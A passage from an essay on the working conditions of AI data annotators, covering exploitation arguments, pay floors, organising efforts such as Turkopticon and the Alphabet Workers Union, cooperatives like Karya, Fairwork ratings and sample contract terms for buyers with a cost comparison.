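Faraci also points out that the non-worseness claim seems obvious only to people who think only welfare and free choice matter. Someone who also values fairness can consistently say that an unfair deal benefits the worker and is still wrong. The vendor's reply is therefore not decisive, although this doesn't prove that fairness matters enough, and Faraci accepts that no argument can settle the dispute without relying on some moral theory.

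Outsiders may have other options. Viner argues in *Rethinking a Defense of Sweatshops* that everyone has a duty to help create laws and institutions that give sweatshop workers the minimum treatment they are owed. A client that can rewrite its contract with the vendor is closer to a participant in the arrangement than an outsider.

More recently, *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* has argued that people in many standard examples of exploitation give valid consent, and that these cases aren't wrong if valid consent makes an act permissible. This objection is serious when applied to a crowd worker who understands her terms, but weaker when applied to the physician, who has agreed to a task and a price without knowing whom he is helping or what they will do with his answers.

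### Three parts of agency

An annotator's agency consists of the abilities to understand the terms, to refuse or leave the work, and to change the terms. An annotator can have one of these abilities without the others.

| | Understand | Refuse or leave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Knows the price of each task, but has to work out her hourly pay and is told little about end use | Very little; she has no other income | None |
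| Physician | Knows his pay and that he has given up his rights, but not the client or end use | A great deal; he has a hospital job | Very little; the vendor offers a standard contract |
| Volunteer | Good, if the company is honest | Complete | Little, unless the company consults its volunteers |

The physician can leave at any time, but he has no reason to leave over a use of his answers that he doesn't know about. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems without knowing of OpenAI's role were in a similar position. The physician also can't take back the answers he has already handed over by leaving.

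If his pay rose to $300 an hour, he still would not know the client's name or be able to negotiate a clause. The raise could even make leaving harder, because he would depend on the vendor much more if he gave up the hospital job and took out a mortgage based on his annotation income.

Snyder describes workers who can leave and whose terms are set by the market, but who have no voice in their conditions. An annotator can test whether they have a voice by asking for one small change, such as permission to reuse an answer in teaching. If nobody at the vendor has the authority to agree, the annotator can only accept the contract or refuse it.

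Agency and exploitation are therefore separate questions. The crowd worker could understand every clause and still be badly underpaid, and the physician could be paid fairly while having almost no influence over the work.

### Would a pay floor reduce the work?

Suppose a law or a client required the vendor to pay the crowd worker at least $2.50 an hour. The usual objection is that the vendor would buy fewer hours, move the work to another country or have a model do it, and the people the minimum was meant to help would lose their income.

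The objection is strongest where vendors compete hard and make little profit, because they can't absorb the cost, but a buyer with monopsony power can. The early Stanford entry makes a similar point about a monopolist, who may accept a lower price if the law forbids a higher one, because the sale is still worth making.

In the earlier Mechanical Turk example, a task is worth $1 to a requester, who pays 9 cents and gets 100 workers. With an elasticity of 0.1, a pay floor of 30 cents would increase the number of willing workers to about 113. The requester's profit would fall from about $91 to $79, but it would still gain 70 cents on each task and so have no reason to cut the work. A second requester whose tasks were worth only 20 cents would leave. A floor can therefore raise pay for most workers while eliminating the least valuable tasks.

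The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by the economist John Horton on a large online marketplace for freelancers. The marketplace randomly assigned some employers a minimum hourly wage. Those employers paid more, but fewer of them hired anyone, and the hours worked fell substantially. Hours fell partly because employers chose more productive people, who finished sooner. This helps those workers but hurts beginners and others whom employers consider less productive.

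Studies of ordinary jobs are more encouraging. Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues examined 138 increases in American state minimum wages and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years. They found some signs of job losses in industries that compete across borders, as annotation does. In Indonesia, Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that campaigns against sweatshops raised wages sharply at the factories they targeted without a significant fall in employment, although some smaller plants became more likely to close.

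None of these studies measured the effects of a pay floor for data annotation. Together they suggest that a moderate floor would raise pay for most low-paid annotators, but that some would lose work. The losses would probably be larger than in restaurants or shops, because a vendor can move labelling abroad within days and a model can do part of it. A floor of $2.50 an hour, or even California's minimum wage, would hardly affect experts paid $200 an hour.

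Annotators' total earnings can rise even if their hours fall. If pay goes from $1.50 to $2.50 an hour and the vendor buys 20 percent fewer hours, annotators as a group earn a third more. Hours would have to fall by more than 40 percent before the group earned less. But the vendor may not spread the cut in hours evenly, and 20 annotators out of 100 could lose all their work.

A pay floor should apply to effective hourly pay, meaning pay divided by all the hours a job takes. If it covers only paid hours, a vendor can meet it and still require unpaid training or waiting. A floor in the client's contract would be harder to avoid by moving the work, because it could apply in every country where the vendor recruits for that client.

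The philosopher Allen Wood suggests dealing with the vulnerability directly by giving resources to people whom others could exploit. A basic income or unemployment benefit would let the crowd worker refuse $1.50 an hour without eliminating any job she wanted to keep. Vendors might then have to offer more, but taxpayers would fund the benefit, and the clients who profit from her labels might pay very little of it.

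## Ways to give annotators more say

By acting together, annotators have won some pay rises and a few good contract terms, but usually from a vendor that the client could replace. The client can often do more, and sooner, by requiring a minimum rate, a right to refuse and a right to appeal in its contract with the vendor.

### Turkopticon and Dynamo

In *Turkopticon*, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman report asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk what they would want in a bill of rights. Of the 67 who replied, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Seven asked for a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task, and 14 mentioned fair pay in general.

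In 2008 the two researchers built Turkopticon, a website and browser extension where workers reviewed requesters, mainly on pay, speed of payment, fairness in judging work, and communication. Before accepting a five-cent task, a worker could check whether the requester often rejected people's work.

*Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016) reports that workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters by January 2016. It cites a 2014 experiment in which requesters with good reputations attracted workers nearly twice as fast as those with bad ones. Effective wages were also about 40 percent higher with well-reviewed requesters. The reviews gave workers information they could act on, even though offering a few extra cents attracted hardly anyone on the site.

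The system relied on a small number of volunteers. In an average month about 1,000 people posted reviews, and about a dozen of them wrote more than 50 each. Reviewers fought over how to review properly, some harassed others, and the founders' attempts to moderate usually caused more trouble. Reviews also couldn't reverse a rejection. One large requester told Irani that reading a worker's email cost him more than he had paid for the task.

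Researchers and workers launched Dynamo in 2014 as a campaigning platform where Mechanical Turk workers could propose actions anonymously and vote on them. One campaign wrote guidelines for academics who posted tasks, and dozens of researchers signed them. In another, workers wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop marketing them as cheap labour. The letters got press coverage, but workers gained no say over Amazon's terms, and in 2015 Amazon doubled its basic commission from 10 to 20 percent. It also closed the account that Dynamo used to verify new members. The academics were probably easier to persuade than Amazon because they had professional reputations to protect and could change the rates they paid without anyone's approval.

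The closure of Mechanical Turk ended Turkopticon's original use. On a successor for platforms like Outlier, annotators would have to review vendors, since they rarely know who the client is, and project code names soon disappear. They could still learn from the reviews how many unpaid hours to expect.

### Organising in Kenya

Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, once earned five cents a message for exchanging romantic messages with strangers. Koebler describes a large recruitment event that the association held in a Nairobi park in February 2026. In October it co-hosted a webinar, which ISOC LIVE announced as *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026). The association has gained members and public attention, but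 no vendor is known to have signed a pay agreement with it.

Content moderators in Nairobi formed their own union in 2023, which is the subject of Mathenge's documentary in *Data Workers Organizing*. Their clearest successes have been preliminary rulings in the lawsuits against Meta. Local organising is weakened because a client can move the work to another firm or country. In response, moderators from nine countries launched a global union alliance in April 2025. Data Workers United, a newer initiative that is too recent to have results, aims to connect data workers worldwide and support their labour disputes, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026).

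### The raters' union in the United States

The Alphabet Workers Union won a raise for Google's raters without the legal right to bargain for them. In 2023, after a petition and rallies on both coasts, raters at the vendor Appen learned that their pay would rise to as much as $15 an hour. Fortune (2023) reported the raise, which the union estimated covered up to 5,000 people. The raters still lacked sick days and basic health insurance. In early 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen. There is no evidence that the raise was the reason, but any raters who lost their jobs when the contract ended benefited little from it.

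The union has had a harder time at GlobalLogic, where generalist raters started at $16 an hour and "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees, started at $20. In January 2025, members used the company's chat channels to send a survey on pay and conditions to about 1,800 colleagues. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic banned using these channels during working hours two weeks later. A manager told staff they could still chat about films and pets, but that money and days off were not appropriate topics.

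Ricardo Levario, one of the organisers, complained to GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi. The head of human resources replied on a Monday morning, and Levario had lost his job by 1 p.m. Union membership then tripled. GlobalLogic fired at least two more workers, and Levario and one of those workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, which at the time had too few members to decide cases. The raters also sent GlobalLogic and Google the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, which listed demands on pay, benefits and job security. No union contract is known to have followed, and GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters later that year.

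A much smaller group, about 25 writers and design analysts who worked on Google's help pages through Accenture, ratified a contract in December 2024. According to Fortune (2024), it bans Accenture from monitoring keystrokes and mouse movements, guarantees permanent remote work and gives staff six weeks' paid time to find a new position if their jobs are cut. They aren't annotators, but annotators would benefit from the same terms. The group was larger until most of its original members were laid off in 2023.

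On 8 April 2026 the labour board ruled that Google and Accenture were joint employers of this group and that Google must bargain too. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that the decision also lets Google contest its status in court. Within two weeks, Google and the union had each asked a different appeals court to review the case, hoping for sympathetic judges. If the courts uphold the ruling, raters could use it to argue that Google must bargain with them as well. But Google could still end a vendor's contract, which Fraizer identifies as the main threat to any deal at GlobalLogic.

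### When agreeing on a price breaks the law

All of these unions organise employees. Contractors have an extra problem, because competition law treats each of them as a separate business. If 50 freelance mathematicians agree not to write test problems for less than $500, they may be fixing prices.

In the United States, self-employed workers who jointly refuse work to raise their pay can break antitrust law, even if their motives are good and their pay is low. In the 1980s about 100 lawyers in Washington refused to take new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers were small operators and the city was the only buyer of this work.

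American antitrust law exempts workers who act together over their wages. The exemption clearly covers employees, but how far it covers contractors is less certain. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in order to get higher pay. The court said it didn't matter whether they were contractors, because they were selling their own labour. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar view in a policy statement in January 2025, but a later commission can drop that policy, and the policy doesn't stop a vendor from suing. Annotators could also argue that they are really employees, but they might have to prove it during a price-fixing case. California has passed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively, but it doesn't cover annotators.

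The European Union is more permissive. Under the European Commission's 2022 guidelines, self-employed people without staff can negotiate collectively with a digital labour platform over their working conditions. The guidelines protect bargaining with the platform, so the mathematicians could negotiate a $500 minimum with a vendor but could not safely agree among themselves to charge every customer $500. Britain has no equivalent general exemption. Australia lets businesses with a turnover under A$10 million bargain as a group after filing a short notice.

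Contractors anywhere can review vendors, publish what they earned on past projects, complain to regulators and sue together, all without agreeing on a price. An individual can also refuse a rate she thinks is too low, but the legal risk starts when several contractors agree to refuse it.

### Karya and the cooperative model

Karya, an Indian non-profit, pays people in poor communities to record and label data in Indian languages. It sets a minimum of about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage, and promises workers the proceeds if it resells their data.

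By mid-2023 Karya had paid about $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people, an average of $27 each, or about five and a half hours' work at the minimum rate. Karya deliberately spreads the work by asking people to let others take over once they have earned about $1,500. For most of them, the work has therefore been a well-paid supplement rather than a job.

It is unclear how much the resale promise has added to workers' pay. Karya would have had to pass on another $800,000 from resales to double the average worker's $27. That would be difficult because a client that orders a dataset for its own use can forbid resale, and a charity that funds one may want everyone to have it free. The $5 minimum is the better reason to copy Karya's model until its resale payments are comparable to its wages.

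None of the large vendors is a cooperative owned by its annotators. READ-COOP, a European cooperative owned by its members, has a similar structure. It runs Transkribus, a handwriting-recognition service trained on transcriptions of old documents. But many of its members are archives, libraries and universities, so people who transcribe for a living have little control over it.

Stocksy, a cooperative of photographers, pays its members at least half of each licence fee. This is easier because a photograph can sell hundreds of times, whereas a client usually buys a set of labels once and wants nobody else to have it. An annotators' cooperative would also need cash to pay its members while it waited for clients to pay. If a client paid 60 days after delivery for 1,000 hours of work at $20 an hour, the cooperative would have to cover $20,000 in the meantime.

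Expert annotators have a better chance of gaining more say, because a laboratory that wants 200 new problems in topology can find few other people to write them. A cooperative that sells a finished benchmark under its own name also faces less legal risk than separate contractors who agree among themselves on a fee, since it has to set a price for its own product.

### What Fairwork's scores can change

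Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, scores platforms out of ten. It awards up to two points for each of five principles, and a platform can't get the second point without the first.

| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Workers get paid on time for all completed work | They earn at least the local minimum wage |
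| Conditions | The platform limits overwork and insecurity | It reduces health and safety risks |
| Contracts | The terms are clear and accessible | The terms are fair |
| Management | Workers can challenge decisions that affect them | The platform prevents discrimination |
| Representation | Workers can organise and make themselves heard | They share in governance or bargain collectively |

The researchers collect evidence from public documents, worker surveys and the platforms' managers. They give a point only if they find enough evidence that the platform deserves it, so a platform can score low because its conditions are bad or because the company wouldn't cooperate.

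The 2023 round covered 15 online platforms, with Mechanical Turk scoring zero and Scale's Remotasks scoring one. It did not cover Mercor or Surge AI, so the scores are little help to an expert choosing between today's largest vendors.

The total score can also be misleading, because a platform that pays everyone promptly but far below the minimum wage could in theory score nine. Anyone using the ratings should look at the pay points first.

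A Fairwork score has no legal force. Some platforms have changed their policies after discussions with Fairwork, but a new appeals policy is much cheaper than a pay rise. Annotators with few alternatives can't do much with a bad score either. The scores would have more effect if large clients refused to buy from vendors that failed on pay, since those vendors would lose money.

### Annotators who help to write the categories

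Most annotators apply categories that someone else wrote. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) tried a different arrangement with journalists and activists who work on violence against women. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries helped label news reports of killings for language that blames victims or excuses perpetrators.

The participants added a category for passive phrasing that hides the killer's responsibility, had the project include photographs, and contributed articles from their own regions. The organisers started with one set of categories for everyone, but moved to separate Spanish and English workshops after discovering, for example, that a harmless-looking English phrase became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, an expression historically used to excuse such killings. Participants also discussed whether anyone should build an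 AI tool for this purpose at all.

Participants had much less control over pay. The first workshop was unpaid. For the next round, people received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, or $100 if they led a group. The 28 who later labelled articles on their own received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five. The researchers set these amounts without consulting participants and had not announced the pay for labelling when that work began. Some payments arrived late because the universities had no good system for paying people abroad.

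Somebody who labelled one article got $40, while someone who labelled 60 got at most $190, or about $3.17 per article. Gao and colleagues wanted to avoid rewarding only volume, but the people who did the most of this distressing work earned the least per article. Feedback was largely positive, though the researchers acknowledge that unhappy participants may have kept quiet. Gao and colleagues thank contributors by name in the paper but don't list them as authors.

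The 28 annotators labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total, and the project took months. Gao and colleagues estimate that a platform might have finished a conventional version in a week. A laboratory that needs 100,000 rankings can't discuss each one in a workshop, but it could pay 30 annotators to test and rewrite the guidelines before thousands of others use them. This would be most useful for subjects such as insults or medical advice, where the people who write the guidelines may not know what they have missed. But agreement would be harder to reach than it was in this project, because these participants already shared a cause.

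### A procedure for buyers

A client can put most of these protections into its contract with the vendor. SOMO argues that the big technology companies set the unfair terms, so they should be able to set better ones. The steps below are in the order a client would take them, and each includes a sample term to adapt with a lawyer.

1. Time a paid pilot. Ask ten annotators to record everything they do, including reading the guidelines. If a task takes them between 6 and 12 minutes, a price based on the median of 8 will underpay the slower half. *"The vendor will pay for the time a task takes, up to 12 minutes, and will extend the limit for good reason."*
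2. Set a floor on effective hourly pay. *"Each month, every annotator will receive at least $20 for each hour spent on tasks, training, tests and required waiting. The vendor will make up any shortfall within 14 days."*
3. Pass the terms down. GlobalLogic raters who came through staffing agencies earned only about two thirds of their colleagues' wages, according to Fraizer. *"The vendor will include these terms in every contract with an annotator or subcontractor. Annotators may enforce them directly."*
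4. Transfer rights only on payment. *"Rights in a piece of work pass to the client when the annotator receives payment for it. The client will delete any work it does not pay for."*
5. Name the kind of use, for instance with the one-page notice described earlier. *"Before annotators accept a task, the vendor will tell them whether military, surveillance or sexual uses are planned, possible or ruled out."*
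6. Allow refusal and appeal. *"Declining a project will not reduce an annotator's rating or access to other work. A person who did not make the original decision will review any disputed rejection or account closure within seven days."*
7. Audit the results. *"The client may inspect time and pay records and interview annotators of its choice without the vendor present. It will hold back 5 percent of the price until the vendor has corrected any underpayment."*

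The last sentence of the third term is very important but easy to leave out. Workers at factories in several countries sued Walmart because its suppliers broke the labour standards in their contracts with it. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2009. Walmart had reserved a right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would, so they couldn't enforce the standards against it.

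Some clients will worry that setting a pay floor makes them look like the annotators' employer. Google used to require its American suppliers to pay at least $15 an hour and provide certain benefits, but it dropped the rule in 2024 while fighting the labour board over joint employment. The concern is reasonable, but if a client sets only a minimum, the vendor still decides what to pay above it.

### What it costs for 1,000 hours

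Suppose 50 annotators each spend 20 hours on tasks for a client, at $20 an hour. Each also spends two and a half hours on training, tests and the notice, and an hour and a half waiting. On ordinary terms, the vendor doesn't pay for this extra time or for the 50 hours of honest work it rejects. The annotators receive $19,000 for 1,200 hours, or $15.83 an hour.

The table compares this with a project on the terms above, assuming that the vendor charges 50 percent more than it pays annotators, which is roughly Mercor's average markup.

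| Cost | Ordinary terms | Proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | $19,000 for 950 hours | $20,000 for 1,000 hours |
| Training, tests and notice, 125 hours | $0 | $2,500 |
| Waiting, 75 hours | $0 | $1,500 |
| Pilot, ten people for four hours each | $0 | $800 |
| Vendor's share | $9,500 | $12,400 |
| Reviewing appeals, 10 hours at $40 | $0 | $400 |
| Audit | $0 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$28,500** | **$39,600** |

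The client pays $11,100 more, an increase of 39 percent. About a quarter of the increase is the vendor's percentage fee on the higher pay, although paying for a training hour takes the vendor little extra work. If the client negotiates a fixed fee of $9,500 instead, the increase falls to 29 percent. The pilot and audit would cost about the same for a project ten times as large.

Savings may offset some of the cost. A vendor that has to pay annotators for waiting time has a reason to schedule work better, and annotators under less time pressure may make fewer mistakes. Nobody has measured whether the savings would cover the cost, so a buyer should budget for the full amount.

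A vendor could also pay for every hour without spending more by cutting the rate to $15.83. Annotators would then know their real hourly pay, but they would earn no more than before. The floor is what raises their pay, so the client should set it before asking vendors for a price.
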